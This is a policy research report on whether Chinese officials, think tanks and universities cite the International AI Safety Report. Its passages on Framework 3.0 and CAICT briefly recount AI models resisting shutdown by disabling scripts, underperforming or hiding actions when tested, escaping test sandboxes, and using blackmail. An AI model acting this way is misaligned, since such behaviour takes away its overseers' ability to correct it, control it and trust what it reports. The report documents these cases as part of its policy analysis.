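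The site dates its copy of the interim edition to 7 February 2025, nine months after the British government published it and nine days after the first full edition replaced it. If the date is right, someone still considered the older text worth posting in the week before the Paris summit. But the site also dates the second edition to 2 February 2026, the day before its release, so its dates are only approximate.

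Fxbaogao also names the British government as the issuer of the interim edition, so its users see the British connection before they open either file. China Daily's readers learn only that the story began at a summit in Britain. University commentators in China had less reason to discuss either country's role. Liu and Yuan at Fudan University, writing ten days after Xu, begin with the 100 experts and ask whether the world has become safer since the first edition.

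## Have Chinese ministries and official documents cited the report?

No Chinese ministry appears to have publicly named the International AI Safety Report, and the main Chinese official documents on AI risk do not appear to mention it. The likeliest explanation is that these documents seldom name any outside assessment, so the report's absence is weak evidence of what officials think of it. Officials may also be avoiding a British-run report, but no evidence found so far points to that specifically.

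### The ministries

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has had the most opportunities to mention the report because it represents China in international talks on AI. Its officials tend to start instead from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy minister, opened with it in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI, brought it up with reporters in July 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026). When a UN commission on science and technology took contributions on AI in November 2025, China (2025) sent a paper that reproduces the initiative.

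A December 2026 search for the foreign ministry and the report's Chinese title found no ministry text containing the report's name. The results included a speech by Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, which he gave in Xi'an before UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed. However, a single search could easily miss a passing remark by a spokesperson.

Ma also spoke about AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes his comments as consistent with China's wish for the UN to play the central role in governing AI. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control. Both were arguing about who should govern AI. The report reviews evidence and has not been approved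 by any government, so it is not much use in that argument, and diplomats could leave it out without having anything against it.

The Ministry of Science and Technology is closer to the report's origins, since its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation there asked for developing countries to have a bigger say. The ministry also oversees the national AI governance committee on which Zeng Yi sits. It would be the natural ministry to tell Chinese readers about the report, but no ministry statement about it has turned up.

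No document from the industry ministry has cited the report either. In the preface to a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the ministry's think tank, CAICT, names only four of its own earlier publications as sources, the oldest from 2021.

The Cyberspace Administration works largely through TC260 and its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, argues that the yearly updates keep the regulator influential. The regulator is interested in subjects the report covers. On 10 September 2026, AI Safety in China led with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

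In October 2025, China also added an article to its Cybersecurity Law that covers AI, including ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. Laws don't include citations, so the amendment isn't evidence for or against official use of the report.

### The main documents

| Document | Date | Risks named | Sources named | Report named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Flaws in the technology; dangers in its use, including help with weapons and effects on jobs and social order | Global AI Governance Initiative | Not found |
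| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | "Unprecedented risks", in general terms | UN Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact | Not found |
| Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | As in 1.0, with more on catastrophic risks | None found | Not found |
| Arms control white paper | November 2025 | AI and dual-use chemicals | None found | Not found |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Loss of control; abuse and malicious use | None found | Not found |
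| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; AI agents; robots; cyberattacks; self-improving AI | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0; unnamed industry coverage, research and tests | Not on pages 1–8 |

Failing to find a citation does not prove that none exists. Framework 3.0 alone runs to about 130 pages in two languages, and a single mention could be in an appendix or the acknowledgements.

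Each version of the framework came out four to eight months after a new edition of the report, so the drafters could have used the latest edition every time. Instead, the introduction to version 1.0 presents the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's initiative. SESEC, a European standards project in China, circulated that version in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the private sector, and guidance for companies needs footnotes less than a scientific review does.

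Version 2.0 kept the first version's structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. An analysis by an American think tank, Carnegie Endowment (2025), found that it discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version did. Hong, a specialist, told China Daily that with this version China was "further aligning with international norms", and gave "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good" as examples. Many governments and companies use these slogans, and Hong did not trace either to a particular document.

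The Action Plan does name foreign texts. In its opening paragraph, Beijing promises to help deliver the commitments in the UN's Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact annexed to it (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)*, 2025). UN member states negotiated both texts, and neither assesses what AI can do. Naming them shows that Chinese drafters will refer to an outside document when it records a commitment by governments.

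The arms control white paper of November 2025 overlaps less with the report than its subject would suggest. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that the white paper raised AI-driven risks only for chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, and not in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the best-known dangers in Bengio's report, so a drafter working from it would probably have started with them. The newsletter suggests that China may have chosen chemicals to highlight a workshop it had led on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

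### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. The drafting group included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) went further, telling foreign readers that "the Chinese government" had issued the framework.

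In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the non-binding framework to a ruler that regulators can hold against a company. The interview appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Wen thought the biggest change from the earlier versions was the attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and can now cause damage in the physical world.

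Much of the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) resembles Bengio's report. The framework says that AI has begun to show signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction escape human prediction and control. It lists threats to human survival among the risks that need prompt action, and calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks.

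A box on page 4 describes three kinds of unexpected behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and got into real outside systems.

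The drafters attribute all this to 业界相关报道, roughly "relevant coverage in the industry", without naming a company, laboratory or publication. The wording weakly suggests that they relied on news coverage rather than a report such as Bengio's, because 报道 normally means news coverage, while the word for that kind of report is 报告. A second box, on models that carry out cyberattacks by themselves, refers to "relevant research and tests" (相关研究和测试). These could include the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in August 2026, since the box mentions models that got past the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks, but they could equally be Chinese work.

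Neither box names the International AI Safety Report, nor does any other passage on the first eight pages. The drafters would most likely thank an outside body in the acknowledgements, on page 48 of the Chinese text and page 130 of the English. Those have not been checked, so it is not yet clear whether Framework 3.0 leaves the report out altogether.

The officials who explained the framework on television didn't refer to outside assessments either. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre talks about gaps in Chinese testing, such as checks for contaminated training data and for hidden backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies calls China's approach a practical reference for the rest of the world. Both work for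 bodies that helped draft the framework. They were presenting China as a source of ideas on AI safety, so they had little reason to discuss where those ideas came from.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In its first eight pages, the framework names one international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. The framework describes it as an "authoritative" and open platform, and calls for China to use it and similar platforms to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. These tasks do not include a shared review of the scientific evidence, so the organisation is a poor substitute for Bengio's report, and naming it hardly implies a rejection of the report.

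The passage in Framework 3.0 does show where the Cyberspace Administration wants international cooperation to happen. A year earlier, Geopolitechs predicted that the regulator would concentrate on its system at home and let the new organisation represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN. Geopolitechs also expected the new organisation to replace the CnAISDA network as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Framework 3.0 fits the first half of that forecast. It is a little surprising that the passage doesn't mention the UN, which Chinese diplomats normally put at the centre, but the later chapter on building international consensus may mention it.

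### Avoidance or habit?

If Chinese officials leave the report out because Britain runs it, they should be willing to cite similar assessments from sources they like better, especially the UN. If they don't name their sources in general, they should omit the UN's work too.

Framework 3.0 offers a fair test. The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, more than ten weeks before the framework came out, and Bengio spoke to Xinhua at the time about growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. The box on page 4 of the framework covers the same subject. The panel was available as a respectable source without a British connection, but the box credits only "the industry".

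The drafters are just as reluctant to name countries. In a passage on supply chains, they accuse "individual countries" (个别国家) of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global supply of chips and software. They obviously mean the United States but don't name it. Neither politeness towards foreign scientists nor distaste for Western sources can explain this omission.

The drafters do not name Xi either, although they copy his wording. In his July speech, as MIRI quotes it in English, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to strengthen the line of security and prevent abuse and malicious use. The framework's principle on loss of control lists the same four measures in the same order, followed by the same two aims. In the preface, the drafters also promise to answer four "questions of the times"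 (时代之问), which they put in quotation marks without attribution. These are almost certainly the four questions that open Chen and Gu's Global Times article on the speech, beginning with how humans should live with thinking machines. The omission of Xi's name does not suggest that TC260 wanted to distance itself from him, since Chinese readers would recognise the words and the drafters evidently saw no need for a reference.

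This is the best evidence that drafters use sources closely without naming them. It also makes the lack of citations weaker evidence that they didn't use Bengio's report, because they could have used it in the same way.

Diplomatic statements follow looser rules, and one of them praises an outside report. In its autumn 2025 statement to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言* ("Statement under agenda item 9, 'Emerging technologies'"), the Chinese delegation welcomed a report that the organisation's secretariat had published the month before and said it made important recommendations for the governance of AI. This is an endorsement by the standard used for Bengio's report.

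That report covered a training course in Shanghai for 39 people from 28 countries, which the Chinese government had organised with the OPCW. In praising the report, the delegates were also praising their own government's work. The rest of the statement similarly lists Xi's initiative, a UN resolution that China sponsored on helping countries with less AI capacity, and the proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization.

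So the habit has exceptions, and the one found here is a document that gives China credit. Bengio's report gives it less, since China has one seat among the national nominees and no control over the text. The foreign ministry could still have cited that seat as proof of China's good faith, much as China Daily did in February 2026, but there is no sign that it has. This is the strongest evidence that the ministry is avoiding the report. But it depends on not having found such a statement, and diplomats may also have thought the seat too minor to mention.

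The ministries' silence would be strong evidence of avoidance if an official document cited the UN panel, or another foreign assessment of AI risk, for a finding that Bengio's report shares. No such document has turned up. An omission counts only where the author names comparable foreign reports, so this one is uninformative for now. The silence is at least specific to official writing, because Liu and Yuan at Fudan University named and summarised the second edition within three weeks of its release.

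### Why similar content does not prove borrowing

Framework 3.0 and the report could agree on so much without the report having influenced the framework, because both describe the same technology and many of the facts were in the news. The break-out in the framework's third example on page 4 closely matches the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. TC260 must have learned of that incident from another source, because the report's second edition came out five months before it and no further edition followed.

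On 10 February 2026, a week after the report's second edition, the think tank CAICT released a new version of its AI safety benchmark, a set of tests for models. According to AI Safety in China, the new tests covered deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, which are also topics in the report. The dates rule out the second edition as the source of the tests, since a week is far too short to design them. CAICT's staff could have drawn on the first edition or on many other publications.

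Chinese officials have heard the same warnings at home. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that self-improving AI could escape control. He was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where officials also met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton privately, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The preface to Framework 3.0 contains the same point about self-improvement. At Davos in January 2025, about a week before the first full edition of the report came out, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had raised the need to control AI. In September 2026, the warnings that drew attention in China came from Anthropic researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

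A search for the phrase "loss of control" would also count uses with different meanings. In the Carnegie Endowment's translation, Framework 2.0 uses the phrase for knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons spreading to people who shouldn't have it, whereas Bengio's report uses it for people losing control of AI systems themselves.

The overlap is closer on open models. TC260's drafters write that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy with an update. The report's second edition makes nearly the same points. However, the drafters first complain that the company behind a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, that outsiders can hardly audit them and that users can't adjust them. Stephen Casper had said at the Washington seminar in February that closed models have the richer set of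 safety tools. If the drafters did use the report, they did so selectively. They could also have listed these weaknesses without it, since engineers have known about them for years.

Convincing evidence would be closer to the passage from Xi's speech, which has several distinctive items in the same order, or would include an unusual phrase or figure that first appeared in the report. The framework's first eight pages do not contain the rare phrase 证据困境 ("evidence dilemma"), which the British government's Chinese summary uses, or either of that summary's terms for general-purpose AI. They use "foundation models" and "agents" instead.

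The second edition of the International AI Safety Report discussed TC260's Framework 2.0 before version 3.0 came out. Some of the agreement between the report and the framework may therefore have begun on the Chinese side.

The report's findings may also have reached Chinese regulators through contributors such as Zeng, who has worked with people close to the regulators. If the acknowledgements of Framework 3.0 list him or his institute, someone who knows the report well also advised TC260. The drafters would then be more likely to have known of the report's findings, but this would not be a citation.

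## How do Chinese think tanks and scholars use the report?

Chinese experts make little use of the International AI Safety Report. Researchers at Fudan University rely on it for facts and praise it, and an expert group at the World Internet Conference mentions it once. A January 2026 report on AI safety governance by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, cites plenty of similar foreign work but not the International AI Safety Report. None of these writers is known to dispute any of its findings, and those who mention it treat it as international rather than British or Western.

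The table starts with the institutions closest to government.

| Institution | Text | Use of the report | People who also worked on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | AI safety report, November 2025 | Unclear | None known |
| CAICT | AI safety governance report, January 2026 | Not named | None known |
| World Internet Conference | Expert study, November 2025 | One mention | Zeng Yi (panel member) |
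| Tsinghua University | Web page on a scientists' statement, May 2026 | Not named | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (senior advisers) |
| Fudan University | Commentary, February 2026 | Summary of the second edition | None known |
| Fudan University | Study of global AI governance, 2026 | Two findings cited, first full edition praised | None known |
| Concordia AI | Newsletter, December 2025 | Not named | Kwan Yee Ng (writer) |
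| Concordia AI | Survey of AI safety in China, July 2026 | Unclear | Kwan Yee Ng (writer) |

### CAICT

CAICT's January 2026 report on how companies should manage AI risks cites comparable foreign work, so its omission of Bengio's report is informative. The Second Key Update to Bengio's report covered the same subject in November 2025. CAICT was still adding material after that update came out, since its report covers a New York law signed in December.

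Many of their 41 footnotes cite foreign sources. They cite Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, to support the point that safety benchmarks are scarce, and they take advice on incident reporting from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. They also cite the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by more than 100 scientists. They do not cite Bengio's report, though it would have fitted easily among these sources.

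The drafters name Bengio among the scientists who signed a statement in Venice in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Two footnotes also link to British government pages, so the drafters were not avoiding Bengio or Britain.

CAICT also probably knows about the International AI Safety Report. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, spoke at a Shanghai forum in July 2025 that Bengio attended, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. Jeffrey Ding went through a slide version of CAICT's own report in his ChinAI newsletter issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* and concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" global AI governance.

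A more mundane explanation is that CAICT's staff didn't need a review because they relied on individual experiments and news reports about them. They cite tests by Palisade Research, an American research group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84% of the time.

They also argue that attention worldwide has shifted from broad risks to those that hinder industry, and they see the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as part of that shift. People with this view would find a survey of frontier risks less useful. The omission of Bengio's report suggests that it had not become a standard reference at CAICT a year after its first full edition, but is weak evidence of political avoidance.

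CAICT had published another long report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT ranks risks in that report by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rates loss of control a "medium-low priority". It considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely, though less harmful.

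It is unclear whether the November report cites Bengio's. Neither AI Safety in China nor Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI, 2026) mentions a citation, but both are summaries and could easily have omitted a footnote.

The ranking is compatible with Bengio's report, which treats loss of control as a hypothetical future and does not tell governments what to do first. CAICT accepts that the harm could be extreme and sets an order for addressing the risks. Its January report is consistent with this, describing models resisting shutdown as a present problem but placing AI that surpasses human intelligence or becomes self-aware in the "distant future" (远期未来).

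The difference is clearer on weapons. Biological weapons are one of the main dangers in Bengio's report, but the November report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AI Safety in China expressed surprise at this, since Yu had stressed those risks in public. CAICT's comparison of safety tests offers a partial explanation. According to CAICT, foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests mostly check that a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

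### The World Internet Conference and Zeng Yi

Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, co-led the World Internet Conference study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In it, Zeng, Wang and colleagues mention the International AI Safety Report once, in a sentence supported by one of the study's 123 notes. They write that it "promotes the international scientific community to jointly assess" the capabilities and risks of AGI and related frontier technologies.

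The sentence appears in a list of "forward-looking efforts" against global risks, right after the agreement between the Chinese and American leaders to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The placement is favorable, but Zeng and colleagues only mention the report and do not use any of its findings.

The study also gets the report's subject wrong. The report is about general-purpose AI, not specifically AGI, and Zeng, a member of the study's writing group, should have known that. The study has a Chinese edition too, and translators have used 通用人工智能 for both terms, so the mistake may have come from translation. Readers of the English text could conclude that Bengio's report is mainly about systems that may not exist yet.

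Zeng and colleagues mention Britain only in the note, which gives the report's serial number from Britain's technology ministry and a link to the British government's website. Their list of the AI summits' results includes the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but not the report. They present the report as scientists' work, separate from the diplomacy that produced it.

The study takes its evidence about AI risk from other sources, some of them unlikely. Its section on threats to human survival cites a Goldman Sachs jobs forecast and a notice about the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to support the point that harm could spread across borders and industries. Its figures on AI incidents come from the OECD. Bengio's report had far more relevant evidence on catastrophic risks, and a member of that report's panel led the study.

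Soon after mentioning Bengio's report, Zeng and colleagues complain that participation in "international joint assessments of frontier risks is limited". Their example is the development of common standards and joint tests for weapons-related risks, which they say only a few countries are exploring. This fits the joint testing exercises run by the network of AI safety institutes much better than it fits Bengio's report, whose panel members came from 30 countries. The complaint can still sound like a criticism of the report because they have just described it as a joint assessment.

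As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues propose a system centred on the UN. The UN's scientific panel on AI would take a "guiding and coordinating role" and support a mechanism to identify, classify and give early warning of frontier risks. Countries would also publish regular joint tests of the most advanced models. Bengio's writers already do similar work in identifying and classifying risks, but Zeng and colleagues do not propose building on the report or replacing it. They cite the IPCC, which Bengio also took as a model, as an example to learn from.

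A friendly mention from this group is weak evidence that China accepts the report independently, because both co-leaders have contributed to the report. The study's wider list of contributors is more interesting because, besides the CAICT staff, it includes people from the online arms of People's Daily and the state broadcaster CCTV. However, someone who commented on one chapter of the study may not have noticed a mention of the report in another.

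A single search found no other public comment by Zeng on the report. He speaks in public often, so one search is far too little to show that he has made none. Britain expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, and the sentence in the conference study is the only sign so far that Zeng has done so.

Zeng's seat on the panel gets little publicity in China. When China Daily (2025) announced the conference study, it listed four of his posts but not the panel. The newspaper may have copied the organisers' announcement, which would naturally put the posts connected with the conference first.

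### Universities

The Fudan commentary on the second edition matters mainly because it is the only Chinese-language commentary devoted to the report found so far. The original appeared on WeChat. In the English abstract, Liu and Yuan credit the report to experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN.

Liu and Yuan appear to have regarded the report simply as an important international document, since they mention neither Britain's nor China's role in it. They would have mentioned the British government if they had wanted to present the report as Western, or Zeng or the Tsinghua advisers if they had wanted to claim a share of it for China.

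Their title shifts the emphasis slightly, to a "balance between risks and opportunities", while the second edition concentrates on emerging risks. The phrase is closer to the usual official pairing of development and security, though it is also very common in discussions of AI everywhere. The abstract contains no findings or objections. Its question about whether the world has become safer suggests that the authors treated the two editions as a measure of progress.

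The 2026 study by Yao Xu and colleagues, also at Fudan, is better evidence that Chinese scholars accept the report as a source, because it relies on the second edition for two findings about AI agents. The report's best-known Chinese contributors all come from other institutions, so this looks like independent use. But both findings are about what AI can do, so even a Chinese official who thought the report exaggerated the dangers could quote them.

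Chinese scholars can approve of the report and still dislike Western rule-making. In July 2026, Fudan's AI governance centre, CGAIG, argued that global governance should not become a closed system of rules defined by a few countries, and presented China as a supplier of AI as an international public good. The centre has also published a friendly commentary on Bengio's report, which is consistent with that position because the report sets no rules.

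Tsinghua University has closer personal ties to the report than Fudan does, through Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, but there is less evidence that it has used the report. In May 2026, Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The page includes the full text, in Chinese and English, of a statement from the fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London that April.

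The statement covers many of the same topics as Bengio's report. Its signatories warn that people with few resources could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They also write that AI systems outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. Neither the statement nor the introduction names the report. The introduction describes Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a founder of IDAIS but does not mention that he chairs the report.

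CAICT and the World Internet Conference group also cite IDAIS, so all three institutions refer to the dialogues but only one names the report. One reason may be that IDAIS is partly a Chinese project. Yao and Zhang founded it in 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Chinese scientists sign its statements as equals. The statements are also short and recommend specific measures to governments, such as testing models before release and screening synthetic DNA orders. Bengio's report is long and avoids recommendations, which makes it less convenient for anyone writing about policy.

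A count of references to the report would understate Bengio's influence in China, because his warnings can also reach Chinese institutions through statements that he and their own scientists have signed.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI was involved in the report from the start. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast released in the same month as the interim edition, introduced Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a member of the report's writing team. The host expected a largely Western audience, and Ng told listeners that some influential voices had framed AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks. Her place on the writing team helped to counter that claim, but it is little evidence of opinion in Beijing.

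Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, on 14 July, with a companion website. It is unclear whether the survey cites Bengio's report, but a citation would be unsurprising because one of Concordia's staff helped write the report.

Concordia AI helped to write the report, but the December 2025 issue of its newsletter does not mention it, so silence from other organisations is not necessarily a sign of disapproval. The issue covers events into early December, after the Second Key Update came out on 25 November. It also summarises the World Internet Conference study at length without noting that the study names the report. The newsletter is about China, so its editors had no particular reason to bring up an international review. CAICT had more reason to mention the report, because its own January report has a whole chapter on AI governance around the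 world.

Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 also featured Bengio, alongside Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill. The topics included open-weight models and self-improving AI.

According to the newsletter, People's Daily and Xinhua's Economic Information Daily both covered the company's own platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. State outlets can therefore cover the subject of Bengio's report, at least when the findings come from an organisation in Beijing.

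### Experts and officials

None of these texts can be taken as a ministry's opinion. The World Internet Conference study comes closest, because the Cyberspace Administration organises the conference and, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the study could shape the regulator's views. But the newsletter reported that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. It concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks at the conference.

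CAICT's January report is closer to government than its cover suggests. According to ChinAI, the four people who wrote the slide version have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Like the ministries' own documents, the CAICT report does not name Bengio's report, while the Fudan researchers name it freely. This might suggest that people closer to government are less likely to mention Bengio's report.

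Subject matter explains which texts mention the report somewhat better than government ties do. There are too few texts to support an explanation based on government ties, and some don't fit it. Tsinghua's web page and Concordia AI's newsletter omit the report although neither comes from a ministry, and the World Internet Conference group names it despite its ties to the regulator. The Fudan researchers and the conference group were writing about international governance, where an international report is an obvious thing to mention, while CAICT was mostly writing a manual for companies. But subject matter does not explain why CAICT's chapter on the rest of the world mentions the Singapore Consensus and the Venice statement and omits Bengio's report.

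## What changed around the Paris summit of February 2025?

The Paris summit changed how China took part in AI diplomacy much more than how it treated the International AI Safety Report. China sent a vice-premier, signed a final statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign, and gained a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. No serving Chinese official is known to have mentioned the report in Paris, but the final statement does not mention it either, so China was not unusual among the signatories. The only Chinese remark found came from a retired diplomat, who praised the report in front of Bengio and joked about its length.

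### From Davos to Paris

The most senior Chinese warning about AI that winter came before the report, from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. His prepared text, *Special address by Ding Xuexiang* (2025), covers globalisation and China's business environment. He discussed AI safety afterwards, in answer to a question.

According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, because a driver who doubts them will not dare to accelerate. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He wanted the UN to play the central role in making rules, as it had for nuclear safety and biosecurity.

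Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-member top body. Concordia AI considers him the first person to apply the terms "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition" to the international AI race. The first full edition of the report came out eight days later, so he can't have been responding to it. He could have known about the interim edition, though the summary contains no sign that he did.

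DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, in the same month as the International AI Safety Report. China's leaders soon invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to meet Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The report therefore reached a country that was celebrating its own success in AI.

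When the report came out on 29 January, Mila announced that it would inform the discussions in Paris. Bengio presented it at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, a few days before the summit. There he said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). DeepSeek was a source of national pride in China, but no Chinese reply to his criticism has turned up.

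On 7 February, China named Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member, as Xi Jinping's special representative at the summit (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council*, 2025). The same day, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China hoped to build consensus in Paris and promote the UN's Global Digital Compact (CGTN, 2025).

### The final statement

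In his speech, Zhang cited Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and called for AI that does good and for better global governance. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) summarizes the speech without mentioning Bengio's report, though a summary could easily have left out a passing reference. Zhang also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, someone who attended several side events described the Chinese delegation as low-key.

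An early list of signatories to the AI Action Summit statement has 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain declined to sign, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. US Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit against "excessive regulation".

The statement does not name the International AI Safety Report, which had grown out of the Bletchley summit and appeared less than two weeks before the Paris meeting. The omission is telling because the signatories acknowledged so much other work, including the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, an African Union strategy and the efforts of the OECD and the G7. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to set up a scientific panel at the UN.

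China was one of many countries to do this. Of the 29 countries that Britain listed in 2023 as having agreed to support the report, 23 signed the Paris statement. France, the summit's host, had also contributed a ministerial foreword to the report.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative noted the report's interim edition and looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". China attended the ministers' session but did not adopt the statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024).

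Beijing's reason for staying out of the statement is unknown. The paragraph on the report is unlikely to be the reason, because it asked little of anyone. A government with doubts about the text would have found more to object to elsewhere in the statement, where the ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models and planned to help define thresholds for severe risk.

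### Fu Ying and the 400-page translation

The warmest Chinese comment on the report came from Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, who shared a panel with Bengio at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. In *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the English account published by the centre she leads, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, she says that the report "received much attention in China". The centre's Chinese version, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit"), has only 受到关注 ("received attention").

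Fu also quoted the report's statement that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes, and called it thought-provoking. Quoting it with approval was a mild endorsement, but the statement doesn't describe any particular danger, and a diplomat could agree with it without committing herself to much.

She was more teasing on stage. She thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and she hadn't finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

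That joke is the only sign so far of a complete Chinese translation. Fu can't have meant the British government's Chinese text, which is only a summary and went online about a week later. No translation of that length has turned up in public, so she may have had a private copy or a machine translation. Even so, somebody took the trouble to produce it within two weeks of the report's release, over the Chinese New Year holiday. That effort is better evidence of interest among Chinese experts than her remark about "much attention", which no press coverage found so far supports.

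The Chinese version of her remarks writes Bengio's name as 本乔, so a search for Chinese mentions of the report would have to include that variant too.

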